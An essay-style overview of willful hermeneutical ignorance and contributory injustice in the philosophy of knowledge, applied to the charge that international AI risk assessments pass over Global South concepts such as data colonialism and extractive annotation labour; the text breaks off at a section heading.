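# Willful hermeneutical ignorance toward Global South concepts of AI harm

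## The charge and the ideas it rests on

Willful hermeneutical ignorance is a term from the philosophy of knowledge that Gaile Pohlhaus introduced in 2012. "Hermeneutical" means having to do with interpretation. People in a dominant social position show this ignorance when they refuse to learn or use concepts that people in marginal positions have developed to make sense of their own lives. Kristie Dotson, working on a closely related problem, wrote of "contributory injustice", the wrong done to someone whose knowledge such a refusal shuts out.

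Some critics of AI governance charge that the bodies assessing the gravest risks of advanced AI pass over concepts of harm already in use in Africa, Asia and Latin America. The main concepts are data colonialism (the thesis that taking data from human life for profit continues the appropriation of historical colonialism), digital dependency (a country's lasting reliance on foreign-controlled computing, models and platforms) and extractive annotation labour (the badly paid work of labelling and filtering the material AI systems learn from).

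### The complaint

Michael Geoffrey Asia used to spend eight hours a day in Kenya annotating pornography, frame by frame, for a data-labelling company. He is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, which organises workers like him. 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* reports that a speaker named Angela reminded an association meeting in Nairobi that a British imperial company had once ruled the region, and said that labellers were living under companies again: "We are just products, part of their operation."

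In May 2024, 97 labellers, content moderators and other AI workers in Nairobi had made a similar case in Foxglove's *Open letter to President Biden from tech workers in Kenya* (2024). They describe watching beheadings and child abuse, often for more than eight hours a day and in many cases for less than two dollars an hour. They call their conditions "modern day slavery", but say they want more of these jobs, on decent terms.

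Officials tend to talk about ownership. Mondli Gungubele, South Africa's deputy minister of communications, told a technology festival in Cape Town that much of the value in African users' data still leaves the continent, as Tredger reported in *Africa urged to cement digital sovereignty* (2026). But he also counted investment by global cloud providers as progress in the same speech.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the best-known international assessment of AI risk, divides the subject differently. It sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and splits these into eight headings, from cyberattacks to loss of control. No heading covers who owns the data or who labels it. One heading covers labour, but the executive summary discusses it in terms of the jobs that AI may automate, with writers as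 the example.

The two cases show that people in Kenya and South Africa have words for the harm. They don't show that risk assessors heard the complaint and rejected it, because the Nairobi workers were writing to a president about trade and Gungubele was speaking to an industry audience.

### Why a missing concept can be an injustice

In *Epistemic Injustice and the Preservation of Ignorance*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker (2016) examines the ignorance that unfairness creates or keeps in place. She accepts that good practice in matters of knowledge is always selective, since an assessment that tried to include everything would be useless, and that a great deal of ignorance is harmless or even helpful.

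She distinguishes two forms of the unfairness. In testimonial injustice, a hearer gives a speaker less credibility because of prejudice. The hearer need not hold any prejudiced belief, since the bias can work through habit. A hearer who discounts what the speaker knows for this reason stays ignorant of it. Doubts, evidence and new ideas get lost in the same way.

Hermeneutical injustice concerns the concepts, terms and standards of judgement that people use to make sense of experience, which philosophers call interpretive or hermeneutical resources. Every society has a shared pool of them, which almost anyone can draw on and expect almost anyone else to understand. Groups with more power contribute more to the pool. Fricker calls a group hermeneutically marginalised when it has less than a fair chance to contribute. Its members run a higher risk of having an experience that they badly need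 to explain to an employer, a police officer or a jury but cannot, because the shared pool lacks the concept. Hermeneutical injustice is this unfair inability to make an experience understood. Testimonial injustice contributes to it, because when hearers keep discounting a group's reports, the ideas in those reports never reach the pool.

Fricker's main example is Carmita Wood, whose story she takes from Susan Brownmiller's memoir of the American women's liberation movement. A man at Wood's workplace was sexually harassing her before that term existed. She found his conduct upsetting, intimidating and demeaning, but sensed that none of those words quite captured it. Wood then found a group of women who talked through their experiences together. They arrived at the label "sexual harassment" and demanded that it enter the general vocabulary. Without the term, neither Wood nor her harasser had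 understood what he was doing. This hurt Wood, but it did him little harm and helped him carry on.

Wood's case is at the maximal end of a range, where the sufferer cannot make full sense of the experience even to herself. Fricker's example of the minimal end is Joe, the hero of Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*, an educated white man whom a religious fanatic is stalking. Joe understands what is happening and could explain it to nearly anyone, but the police, the only people he needs to reach, have no box for it on their form.

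Fricker also describes midway cases between the two, in which a whole community has a working concept that outsiders do not share. Her example is the children of Caribbean immigrants in post-war Britain. White Britons thought about immigration in terms of "acceptance" or "rejection". The immigrants' children thought of themselves as citizens, so they did not see acceptance as Britain's to grant or withhold. They understood this easily among themselves but had trouble explaining it to people who had no concept of a black British citizen. Wood's group was in the same position within a few years, once feminists were using the term "sexual harassment" freely and employers were not.

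The complaint about AI falls between Wood's case and Joe's, if it is a case of hermeneutical injustice. Unlike Wood, the Nairobi labellers already have a description, one with a history, and scholars have built theories around similar ideas. Joe's obstacle was a single listener, but here the supposed gap is between communities where "colonial" or "extractive" is an ordinary way to classify what AI companies do and a professional community that classifies AI harms differently.

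The "if" is there because some omissions involve no missing concept. Fricker's example is the absence of black soldiers from British films about the Second World War. The film-makers had every concept they needed to include them, but the knowledge that these soldiers had served was missing. Much of the Nairobi letter is similar. Anyone can understand "less than two dollars an hour", and an assessor who leaves it out has neglected a fact (or judged it off the subject). There is a conceptual gap only if the assessor knows about the wages and the exported data but cannot see, or will not consider, why someone would class them together as an AI harm with a colonial pattern.

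Fricker treats hermeneutical injustice as structural, with no individual perpetrator. A hearer may be at fault, for instance for resisting a new meaning out of self-interest, but the injustice can occur without such fault. Whether a hearer is to blame depends on how far one could reasonably expect her to notice that she lacked a concept. The charge against the risk assessors goes further because it alleges a refusal, so it also rests on work by Pohlhaus and Dotson.

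### Frontier-risk forums

In this report, a frontier-risk forum is a body or meeting mainly concerned with severe risk from the most capable AI models. The most visible are the AI safety summits, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, followed by South Korea, France and, in 2026, India. A network of AI safety institutes links the government bodies that test advanced models. The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal chairs it, the UK AI Security Institute and the Quebec institute Mila supply the secretariat, and the writers have full discretion over the content. The United Nations also has a scientific panel on AI, but Bengio and colleagues describe its concerns as broader than their own, which would put it outside the definition.

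Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda are among the more than 30 countries and organisations with nominees on the report's advisory panel, but the panel gives technical feedback and does not write the report. In the list of contributors, none of the lead writers, chapter leads or members of the writing group gives an affiliation in Africa or Latin America, though the senior advisers include one professor in Brazil and one in Chile. Affiliation is a poor guide to where people come from, and an even poorer one to what they think. But representation does not by itself answer the charge against the forums either. Png (2022), in *At the Tensions of South and North*, discusses what critics of development call the paradox of participation, in which an institution includes people proportionately without changing who has the power to set its agenda.

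### What "Global South" means

"Global South" here means the countries of Africa, Latin America, Asia and Oceania with a colonial or dependent past and little share in frontier AI. The label is more political than geographical. Radiya-Dixit and Christin (2025), in *Same Stereotypes, Different Term?*, trace it to the American activist Carl Oglesby, who used it in a 1969 essay against the Vietnam War. In the 1980s the German politician Willy Brandt drew a line between rich and poor countries by income per head, and the term spread as a more palatable substitute for "Third World". The usual United Nations grouping includes Asia except Japan, South Korea and Israel, and Oceania except Australia and New Zealand.

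The term "Global South" covers more than half of humanity, so it is bound to mislead in some cases, most plainly that of China. China has a history of foreign invasion and a long record in Third World politics, but it also has technology companies that rival the American ones. Png notes that observers have described its digital investments abroad as everything from neocolonialism to a real alternative to Western domination. A definition limited to countries with little share in frontier AI leaves China out, but it conflicts with the way many people use the term.

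The label "Global South" also hides divisions within countries. Governments and business elites in the South can exploit their own populations, and Radiya-Dixit and Christin cite earlier work that describes Aadhaar, India's national identity database, as an example. Poor and marginalised communities in rich countries are no better placed to have their concepts heard, and Gwagwa and Mollema (2024) state in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* that hermeneutical injustice from AI affects them too. So a government minister's phrase does not necessarily express the concepts of the people who label the data, and a concept from a poor district of Detroit might have as good a claim to attention as one from Nairobi.

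Many of the 20 AI ethics scholars and practitioners whom Radiya-Dixit and Christin interviewed disliked the term "Global South" and felt that funders and research institutions pressed them to use it anyway. They associated it with stereotypes of technological illiteracy and with the idea that influence runs only from rich countries to poor ones. The two researchers advise naming particular regions and communities instead. That is good advice for the charge too, since concepts of AI harm come from particular communities rather than from the Global South as a whole.

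### From feminist philosophy to writing about AI

These philosophical ideas all predate their application to AI. *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI* (Mollema, 2025) traces the notion of epistemic injustice, a wrong done to someone as a knower, to twentieth-century Black feminist theory, and notes its place in critical race theory. Most later writers start from Fricker's account. Fricker credits Pohlhaus, Dotson and José Medina with drawing attention to communities that have good concepts but cannot get outsiders to use them.

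The philosophy of race contributed the idea that not knowing can serve an interest. Charles Mills used the term "white ignorance" for a racially dominant group's motivated failure to take in facts about the people it dominates. He expected to find it worldwide, because European colonialism had shaped the modern world. In a passage that Fricker quotes, he says one of its mechanisms is the "exclusion from accepted discourse of non-white categories and frameworks of analysis". Fricker thinks most white ignorance involves bad handling of evidence rather than a shortage of concepts. She allows that it overlaps with hermeneutical injustice when a dominant group has an interest in keeping a concept out and succeeds, but she calls such cases non-standard. The critics' charge against the frontier-risk forums depends on a case close to this kind.

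Writers on AI have mostly applied Fricker's two original terms, testimonial injustice and hermeneutical injustice, to AI systems. *Equity Bias* (2026) attributes testimonial injustice to models that diminish other voices because they learned from the data of dominant groups. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) finds a source of hermeneutical injustice in the gap between a language's vitality among its speakers and its limited presence in digital form.

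Gwagwa and Mollema come closer to the present question because they write about governance. They worry that the United States, the European Union and China make the rules for AI while countries of the South accept them, leaving Southern experience out of the world's understanding of AI's risks and benefits. They want hermeneutical injustice and "cultural imposition" to count as significant global risks, as existential risk from superintelligence does. They call the colonial comparison an insightful metaphor, but do not argue that exporting legislation is itself colonialism. However, hermeneutical injustice is Fricker's term, and it can occur without anyone's refusal.

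The later ideas have begun to appear. Mollema's taxonomy includes contributory injustice as a separate category. Under the invalidation of epistemic labour, it also lists data labelling, in which workers in the South sort images under concepts and correct a system's classifications but get no credit in the finished product. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi, 2026) gives formulas for both contributory injustice and willful hermeneutical ignorance. Let $i_c$ stand for the collective stock of interpretive resources and $i_{m\to c}$ for what marginalised people succeed in adding to it. Contributory injustice is then the shortfall $|i_c - i_{m\to c}|$. Willful hermeneutical ignorance is $|i_c - i_{h\leftarrow c}|$, where $i_{h\leftarrow c}$ is the part of the stock that a hearer actually uses.

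Quaresmini and colleagues designed these measures for auditing platforms, tested them on a simulated recommender system, and say that they do not capture everything that makes the injustice wrong. Applying the formulas to a risk assessment would create two problems. First, they define willful ignorance as an intentional restriction, but the subtraction has no term for intention, so a hearer who has never come across a concept scores the same as one who has studied and dismissed it. Second, their ideal for contributory injustice is that every marginalised resource enters the common stock, which no document of finite length could achieve, however fairly it was written.

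## Willful hermeneutical ignorance

A formula that only subtracts cannot distinguish a hearer who has never encountered a concept from one who has encountered and rejected it. Pohlhaus (2012) discusses the second kind of hearer in *Relational Knowing and Epistemic Injustice*. She argues that dominantly situated people can continue to misunderstand or ignore whole parts of the world by rejecting the concepts of marginally situated people. She calls this willful hermeneutical ignorance and presents it as a kind of epistemic injustice that Fricker's 2007 book on the subject left out.

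People are "dominantly situated" when their social position lets their experience shape the concepts most people use, and "marginally situated" when it doesn't. The same person can be both. For example, a government minister in Pretoria may be marginally situated in a meeting about frontier AI but dominantly situated in a meeting with data labellers.

### Two ways in which knowing is social

Feminist philosophers had long said that knowing is social, and Pohlhaus separates two things they meant by it. One is that knowers are situated. A person's social position repeatedly puts them in the same kinds of situation, which shapes what they habitually notice. A hotel cleaner, for example, learns to tell from a manager's voice when a complaint is coming, which a guest never needs to do. Social position makes some things easier to notice, but being poor, black or female doesn't automatically give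 anyone knowledge.

The other is that knowers are interdependent. Languages, concepts, methods of inquiry and standards for judging a story belong to communities, and nobody creates them alone. According to jzhao.xyz's *hermeneutical injustice*, a reader's notes on the paper, Pohlhaus draws on the philosopher Lynn Nelson, who argued that no experience is "immediate" because communal ways of organising things shape them all. Pohlhaus also cites Wittgenstein's remark that a language only one person could in principle understand would not be a language.

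Harm arises when people who live differently share one stock of concepts and some of them have much more say over it. A group that runs the schools, courts and newspapers will tend to keep the concepts that work for it, and these become the common ones. Being situated would do no harm if people each had their own concepts, suited to their own lives, and neither would being interdependent if they all lived alike, since the common concepts would then serve them equally well.

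Marginally situated people also have to use the common concepts, since they must deal with employers and officials, but these concepts fail more often in their lives. In a chapter of *The Routledge Handbook of Epistemic Injustice* (Kidd, Medina and Pohlhaus, 2017), Kim Hall cites Pohlhaus's point that such people are well placed to know how badly the dominant concepts fit much of life. Hall's own example is the division of everyone into two genders and two sexual orientations, which fails first for people who fit neither category.

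People who notice a gap in the common concepts can then work with others in the same position to adjust an old concept or build a new one. They need each other for this because marginally situated people are as interdependent as anyone else. Afterwards they have their own concepts as well as the common ones, while the dominant group still has only the common ones and has no reason in its daily life to think it needs others.

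### Dismissing a concept unlearned

One of Pohlhaus's examples of what can happen next is the term "date rape", which names rape by a man whom the victim knew and had agreed to go out with. A man who hears the term for the first time may already have a concept of rape, in which the attacker is a stranger, and a concept of a date that went badly. Together these seem to cover everything he has experienced or heard his friends describe. The new term looks to him like an exaggeration, perhaps a contradiction, and he dismisses it without ever using it. He hasn't asked which dates it would put in the same class as an attack by a stranger, or what a woman might tell him if she expected him to know the term.

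This is pre-emptive dismissal, which means rejecting a concept before learning to use it. Argument rarely corrects it, because much of the evidence for such a concept can be seen only by using it. A man who counts only attacks by strangers as rape will conclude that all rapists are strangers. If a woman keeps insisting otherwise, she seems to him to be inventing a problem, and he trusts her a little less the next time. His power also lets him get through life without her concept, whereas a woman who refused to learn how the police and the courts define rape would soon suffer for it.

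Everyone dismisses some concepts without learning them. A doctor can decline to use horoscopes in a diagnosis without learning to cast them, and an inquiry that tried out every idea would never end. Pohlhaus therefore needs a reason why hearers should learn this concept rather than any other, and her account of situated knowers provides one. The people offering the concept are in a better position than the hearer to tell where the common concepts fail. That is a reason to try the concept, but it doesn't establish that the concept is good, because a group can be right that something is missing and still propose the wrong concept to fill the gap. According to the notes at jzhao.xyz, Pohlhaus also accepts the philosopher Sandra Harding's stronger claim that marginal positions lead to more objective knowledge, not just different knowledge, but the charge against the frontier-risk forums doesn't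 depend on that claim.

Assessors of frontier AI have a professional position as well as a social one. They test models, read incident reports and estimate the chance of disaster, and little of this work raises questions that the concept of "data colonialism" would answer. The phrase might well look to them like rhetoric about trade. An assessor would be dismissing the concept pre-emptively if they rejected it on that impression, without finding out what its users group under it and what consequences they expect, but not if they learned it, applied it to the evidence and found that it explained nothing.

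### The trial of Tom Robinson

Pohlhaus develops her theory through a disagreement with Fricker over a fictional trial. In Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, set in Alabama in the 1930s, a black man named Tom Robinson stands trial for raping Mayella Ewell, a white woman. The evidence favours him, because whoever beat her hit mostly with his left hand, and Robinson has been unable to use his left arm since boyhood. An all-white jury convicts him anyway.

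In the chapter *Testimonial Injustice*, Fricker (2007) treats the verdict as a case of that injustice. Racial prejudice leads the jurors to give a black witness so little credibility that they cannot take his word over a white woman's. Her remedy is for hearers to suspect the influence of prejudice on their judgment and give the speaker more credibility to compensate.

Pohlhaus finds this diagnosis incomplete, and Robinson's testimony illustrates why. He says that he did odd jobs for Mayella because he felt sorry for her, and that he ran from the house when her father appeared, although he had done nothing wrong. The jurors are ready to interpret a black man's pity for a white woman as insolence and running away as a sign of guilt. Even a juror who resolved to treat Robinson as an honest witness could find his story odd. Running was sensible for a black man in that town, but the juror would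 be judging him by an idea of how innocent men behave that came from the lives of white men.

The black spectators in the gallery understand Robinson easily. He has a concept for what has happened to him, which Carmita Wood at first did not. The jurors lack the standards of judgement they need to understand him, but they could learn them from people sitting a few yards away. Their social position explains why they had never needed to ask when an innocent man would run, but not why they still don't know by the end of the trial. They still don't know because they didn't want to depend on black people for their understanding of the town.

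One difficulty with the example is that white people in the town seem to have the concept that explains Robinson's running. Shortly before the trial, a group of white men comes to the jail to lynch him, and the townspeople know well what can happen to a black man whom a white woman has accused. They refuse to let this knowledge count when they judge his conduct. Pohlhaus's theory can accommodate this, because interpretive resources include standards of judgement as well as words. But the jurors then look less like people missing a concept and more like people refusing evidence, which is how Fricker would later classify much racial ignorance.

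### Learning a concept from someone else's life

Dominantly situated people can still learn concepts that come from other people's experience, even though they cannot have that experience themselves. A doctor who has never had a migraine can learn to recognise one, and a man can learn to recognise date rape. The notes at jzhao.xyz compare trying to experience the world from another position to disability simulation, such as a sighted person wearing a blindfold for an hour to find out about blindness. Some philosophers call what comes with a position a "perspective" and what comes from critical work on that position a "standpoint", which people in other positions can also reach.

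The word "willful" depends on this. If social position settled what anyone could understand, there would be nobody to reproach for failing to understand.

Learning a concept means practising it on cases, taking correction from people who already use it and letting the results change what one notices, not just repeating a definition. In the meantime, learners have to rely on other people's judgement about a part of the world they can't check directly, which is uncomfortable for anyone used to being the expert. "Uptake" here means learning a concept well enough to reason with it and letting it affect what one counts, measures or concludes.

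In *On hermeneutical openness and wilful hermeneutical ignorance*, Landström (2022) uses an idea from the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer to describe the attitude that openness requires. Everyone approaches a subject with prejudgements from their own tradition, and nobody can clear these away in advance. But a hearer can temporarily suppose that what the other person says is true and see which of her own assumptions it conflicts with. She may then confirm, revise or give up those assumptions. The jurors would have had to suppose that an innocent man ran, and ask what the town must be like if he did.

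Landström sees willful hermeneutical ignorance as a failure of this openness, and recommends openness as a way to correct the individual's part in the injustice. The supposition is provisional, so it doesn't oblige anyone to agree in the end. Gadamer's work poses problems for feminists, though. Landström reports complaints that he neglected power and privilege, and cites Georgia Warnke's observation that traditions pass on racism and sexism along with what is worth keeping. A hearer whose tradition has taught her that certain people exaggerate may ignore them while believing she is open-minded.

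### Whose concepts are the "collective" ones

Pohlhaus was one of several philosophers who thought that Fricker's original account misidentified whose concepts were lacking. Rebecca Mason argued in 2011 that Fricker described a society's dominant concepts as "collective" when they belonged to the dominant group. A marginalised group can understand its own experience and talk about it freely even if it goes unheard in the wider society. Calling the dominant concepts "collective" obscures this, because it seems to imply that nobody has the concepts they lack. Mason concluded that a gap in dominant concepts may involve two kinds of not knowing, one an injustice that marginalised people suffer and the other an ignorance for which dominant people are to blame.

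José Medina makes a related criticism in *Hermeneutical injustice and polyphonic contextualism* (2012). He accepts Fricker's view that context matters but argues that more contexts need to be considered. Any society contains several interpretive communities, so a gap in interpretive resources rarely affects all of them equally. An experience that nobody can discuss in a courtroom may be an ordinary topic in a nearby home. Medina also holds that individuals share responsibility for such silences and can collude in hermeneutical injustice by listening poorly.

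In her 2016 reply, Fricker concedes more about emphasis than about doctrine. Her shared pool holds only concepts that nearly everyone understands, so a concept that only one community understands is not yet in it, however well it works there. Part of the dispute is therefore about a word, but Fricker also rejects Medina's conclusion that hermeneutical injustice has individual perpetrators. In her view, someone who refuses to listen does something bad and may wrong the speaker, but is the perpetrator only of her own part, not of the broader injustice.

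This difference matters to anyone accusing a committee. Fricker would hold an author responsible for dismissing an unfamiliar concept, but would explain the concept's absence mostly by the arrangements that had excluded its users from the discussion. Mason would say that an account that begins with those arrangements is likely to miss what the author did.

Fricker points out that a group sometimes does better to keep its concepts to itself, which complicates any allegation of refusal. She cites a radio interview in which the novelist Alice Walker recalled growing up under segregation in the American South. Walker's parents taught their children to see white people as "very stunted", and the family discussed them as if they were the weather. This understanding was sound and helped protect the family, and sharing it with white neighbours would have been pointless or dangerous. The neighbours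 were ignorant, but they can hardly have refused an idea that nobody had shared with them. A risk assessor can look up a theory in a published book, but not a remark made at a labellers' meeting in Nairobi.

### White ignorance and blame

Charles Mills's "white ignorance" is similar to willful hermeneutical ignorance but distinct from it. It also concerns a dominant group that fails to know what it would rather not know, but Mills requires that race play a significant causal part in the failure. A racist's contempt or self-regard may distort his view of the facts, but a person without prejudice may also be ignorant because society has suppressed the relevant knowledge. Mills's example is the belief that black Americans generally had the same opportunities as whites after slavery ended. Someone could believe this without ill will, for instance because schools had left out the history, and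 need not be white.

Fricker separates white ignorance from hermeneutical injustice partly because white ignorance normally involves no conceptual gap. The racist has all the concepts he needs but lacks the discipline to apply them responsibly. She also separates the two by blame. White ignorance usually comes from a self-serving fault, such as resistance to learning where one's advantages come from, whereas a hearer who fails to understand in a case of hermeneutical injustice is usually blameless. Some hermeneutical injustices don't belong to a pattern of oppression. Fricker's example is teenagers in the early 1960s who could not get their parents to see what was so great about rock'n'roll.

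Willful hermeneutical ignorance combines the missing shared concept of hermeneutical injustice with the fault of white ignorance. Fricker allows this overlap as a non-standard case, which she illustrates with an imagined society that suppresses concepts as well as facts, but only among whites. These whites lose knowledge, but in Fricker's view they do not suffer hermeneutical injustice, because the same ignorance protects their advantages.

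A real development resembles her imagined one. Falbo (2022), in *Hermeneutical Injustice*, reports the philosopher Luvell Anderson's argument about "postracial" politics, which calls on everyone to move beyond race. Anderson thinks such movements work to erase the concept of race itself, and that without it the experiences of people of colour become very hard to explain. If he is right, a society can lose a concept it already had, and many of the people who help remove it may think they are being fair.

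Fricker offers a test for whether someone in such a case is to blame: "If she could have known better, then she should have known better." The test is hard to apply because she often needs the missing concept to notice that anything is missing. *Wilful hermeneutical ignorance to the (qualified) rescue of knowledge-first* (2024) argues that a willfully ignorant belief counts as unjustified only by appeal to factors outside the ignorant person's awareness. The belief may be quite reasonable given what she is aware of. Evidence against her would then have to come largely from her surroundings, such as what others had told her, what was in print, and what she stood to lose by listening.

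### When a worse concept gets there first

All these accounts of hermeneutical injustice assume that a concept is missing somewhere, and Falbo includes Pohlhaus and Dotson with Fricker here. Pohlhaus and Dotson describe willful ignorance as maintaining a gap in the dominant stock of concepts, even when a marginalised community uses the missing concept every day. Falbo argues that filling the gap may not end the injustice, because even when everyone has a concept, people can still apply a distorting one instead.

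Her example is Brock Turner, a swimmer at Stanford University whom two passers-by caught sexually assaulting an unconscious woman, Chanel Miller. The concept of a rapist had been in general use for decades, as had that of a golden boy, who is white, athletic, popular and probably at an elite university. News media tend to portray rapists as loners, strangers or monsters, so for many people the two concepts clash. Turner fit the image of a golden boy, and his father wrote to the judge about the inner strength that years of competitive swimming had given him. A new word would not have helped Miller, because the right word already existed and the image of the golden boy made it harder for people to apply that word to Turner.

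Falbo argues that the clash is possible because concepts not only make experience intelligible but also put people into roles and set expectations of how they should behave. She draws on the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins, who wrote about "controlling images" of black women in the United States. One was the "mammy", the faithful servant who takes better care of her white employers than of her own family. This image made domestic service seem the natural place for black women, and it served as a standard for judging those who wanted something else. A servant who complained about her pay had to contend with this image of devotion as well as her employer's interests.

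A legal category can have a similar effect. Falbo cites Katharine Jenkins on wives in England before 1991, when the law did not recognise rape within marriage. Being a wife meant lacking full legal control over who had sexual access to one's body. Teaching people the word "rape" would not have changed that while the concept of a wife stayed the same.

Falbo calls hermeneutical injustice "negative" when it arises from a lack of concepts and "positive" when it arises from distorting ones. Critics of the frontier-risk forums can therefore look for distorting concepts as well as missing ones, since a document can contain the right word and still mislead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* may mislead in this way under its labour heading, where it emphasises automated jobs. Readers who have learned to think of AI's effect on labour as job loss may conclude that Nairobi's data labellers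 have gained, because AI has given them jobs.

But distortion is harder to prove than omission. AI does automate jobs, and "job loss" accurately describes what happens to the people who held them, whereas the mammy stereotype misrepresented the women it was applied to. To prove distortion, critics would have to show that the heading leads readers to misjudge the labellers, not just that it leaves something out.

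## Contributory injustice and the six conditions of the charge

Willful hermeneutical ignorance is a fault in a hearer, and contributory injustice is the wrong a speaker suffers because of it. The jurors at Tom Robinson's trial would have been ignorant about their own town even if they had never sat on a jury. They wronged Robinson because he was telling them something that their refusal kept them from understanding.

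### Dotson's definition

Dotson's (2012) *A Cautionary Tale* begins with "epistemic agency", the ability to use a community's shared concepts and standards persuasively to help produce knowledge and, if necessary, to revise those concepts and standards. When people lose some of this ability without good cause, it harms them and everyone who relies on the community's knowledge. In risk assessment, the ability to revise concepts and standards matters most. A researcher in Nairobi who may submit incident reports but has no say in what counts as an incident has only half of the agency Dotson describes.

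Contributory injustice, as Dotson defines it, occurs when a hearer keeps using "structurally prejudiced hermeneutical resources", or concepts that unequal power has skewed, and the hearer's willful ignorance in doing so "thwarts a knower's ability to contribute to shared epistemic resources" in their community. *Against hermeneutical gatekeeping* (Clanchy, 2026) quotes this definition.

For Dotson, contributory injustice differs from hermeneutical injustice in two main ways. First, the speaker already has adequate concepts, because they circulate in her own community. Donnelly (2018), in *Epistemic Injustice in White Academic Feminism*, quotes Dotson's remark that people in this position "can readily articulate their experiences". Second, the hearer's refusal causes part of the harm, whereas Fricker's hermeneutical injustice requires no culprit.

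In Donnelly's example, a woman at an office files a complaint about a colleague who comments on her looks and jokes that someone so pretty shouldn't worry herself with corporate life. Several other men respond that she is oversensitive and risks ruining an innocent man's career. They needn't think she is lying. She classifies the event as harassment, and they reclassify it as a threat to a man's job, a concept they already had and were comfortable with. The term "sexual harassment" is well known, since many companies train their staff in it, but these men won't use it the way she does.

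The difference over the speaker's own concepts is less sharp than it looks. Carmita Wood, in Fricker's example, left her job because of the harassment and claimed unemployment benefit. When an official asked why she had quit, she could say only that her reasons were "personal", and he turned her down. Clanchy (2023) notes in *Transparency Politics and Its Limits* that several commentators doubt that Wood failed to understand her own treatment, because she then took her case to a feminist consciousness-raising group. If they are right, her trouble was mainly in explaining it to the official, as it is for the woman in Donnelly's office. The two cases then differ mostly in the refusal, since Wood's official had no term to refuse because nobody had coined it yet.

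### A warning about closed lists

Dotson's paper is mainly a warning that people who set out to identify exclusions can create new ones. McWilliams, in *Testimonial Injustice and the Nature of Epistemic Injustice*, explains how this could happen through what Dotson calls a closed conceptual structure. If a theory recognized only testimonial and hermeneutical injustice, someone with a complaint of another kind would have no complaint at all under the theory that was supposed to help her. Dotson thought that Fricker's 2007 book unintentionally ran this risk. She wanted concepts that stay open to revision rather than a longer list, since she considered a "catchall theory" of epistemic injustice unrealistic. McWilliams adds that Fricker has since signalled that she is open to such revision.

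Dotson revised her scheme two years later. *The Unlevel Knowing Field* (Bailey, 2014) describes the revised version, which sorts exclusions by how much has to change to end them. Ending unfair judgements of credibility requires only a fairer use of existing concepts, while ending a shortage of concepts requires new ones. In "third-order" exclusion, the shared concepts are inadequate in a way that people can't detect while relying on them. Ending it requires questioning large parts of a way of knowing. Dotson had introduced contributory injustice as the third kind in her earlier scheme, so it is the precursor of this category.

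*The relationship between capacity and credibility*, an article on mental capacity law, shows how far a third-order criticism can go. It raises the possibility that the law should abandon the concepts of "capacity" and "best interests", and notes that a United Nations committee on disability rights has called for abolishing legal frameworks built on them. The equivalent for frontier AI would be to ask whether assessors should keep using their present concept of risk, which is a much larger demand than adding a heading to a report.

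It also fits badly with an accusation of refusal. If assessors' concepts prevent them from seeing the defects in those concepts, the assessors look more unable than unwilling to listen. Dotson's 2012 account, in which an identifiable hearer rejects something that was offered, therefore suits the charge against the frontier-risk forums better.

Her warning also applies to that charge, since a forum might escape it and still treat people unjustly in another way. McWilliams, for example, describes "content-focused" injustice, in which the prejudice is against what someone says, regardless of who says it. Catala (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice or Epistemic Oppression?*, gives the example of a white man whose colleagues dismiss him because he works on feminist philosophy. Assessors who had decided that data colonialism was a subject for activists might likewise dismiss a professor in London who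 spoke of it.

### Daniel Blake and the official

Clanchy reframes Dotson's definition in terms of what the speaker needs from the hearer. People sometimes have an interest in a particular person understanding something about them, which Clanchy calls a "transparency interest". Wood, for example, had an interest in the official understanding why she had quit. A member of a marginalised group suffers contributory injustice when she has such an interest in a member of a dominant group understanding her, and it goes unmet at least partly because the hearer's willful hermeneutical ignorance leaves her with, at best, ill-fitting concepts to explain herself. Clanchy defines hermeneutical injustice in nearly the same words, except that the cause is the marginalisation of some group in the making of concepts.

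In this definition, a concept is "available" to a speaker if both she and the hearer know it. That is looser than Fricker's shared pool of concepts, and it allows two specialists to explain themselves to each other in terms that nobody else would follow. Whether a concept "fits" depends on what the hearer is likely to infer from it, an idea Clanchy takes from the philosopher Rachel Fraser. If Wood had told the official that the professor flirted with her excessively, he probably wouldn't have concluded that she had been seriously wronged, but he might well have if she had said that the professor sexually harassed her.

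Clanchy's main example of contributory injustice comes from Ken Loach's film *I, Daniel Blake*. Blake, a Newcastle carpenter, has had a heart attack, and his doctor has told him not to go back to work yet. He applies for Employment and Support Allowance, a British benefit for people whose health limits the work they can do. An assessor asks about simple physical tasks, such as walking without help, raising his arms and using a telephone. He can do them all, so she decides he is fit for work. When he tries to explain what is wrong with him, she won't listen. Blake has to look for jobs he isn't well enough to do, and he dies of a second heart attack on the day of his appeal.

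Blake and the assessor both know the word "disability", so no concept is missing. The concept fits Blake's case badly because the assessor infers from the lack of visible signs that his condition doesn't affect his work. Clanchy takes the assessor's refusal to listen as strong evidence that the assessor's willful ignorance is part of the reason.

Clanchy also considers a more cynical reading, in which the assessor only pretends to draw that conclusion. She understands that Blake is ill but is determined to grant the benefit to as few people as possible, and the questions give her an excuse. Because she understands him perfectly well, the injustice Blake suffers would be neither hermeneutical nor contributory, but of some other kind. Clanchy doesn't try to prove which reading of the film is right. The argument requires only that some real applicants lose their benefits in the way the first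 reading describes.

The same doubt arises about any document that omits a concept. An official might understand digital dependency well but keep it out of a report to avoid embarrassing a country that sells cloud services. Critics might think this worse than ignorance, but it would be a different charge, and the published report could look the same as one written in ignorance. Blake's assessor might also have believed him but had nowhere on her form to record it. Similarly, an author might accept a concept but work under terms of reference that exclude it.

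Another of Clanchy's cases suggests a way to tell some of these apart. American immigration judges can grant asylum to people with a well-founded fear of persecution on certain grounds, including membership of a particular social group. The philosopher Ezgi Sertler found that judges tend to accept female genital mutilation, but not domestic violence, as persecution of women. Her explanation is that domestic violence is common in the United States, so calling it persecution would cast doubt on the country's claim to moral superiority. Judges may hesitate for other reasons too, such as the number of claims that could follow. But they already apply the concept to women in cases of genital mutilation, so inability is an unlikely explanation. Critics of a forum could look for a similar pattern, in which assessors readily apply a concept of harm except when the countries funding the assessment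 cause that harm.

### Claims about oneself and claims about structures

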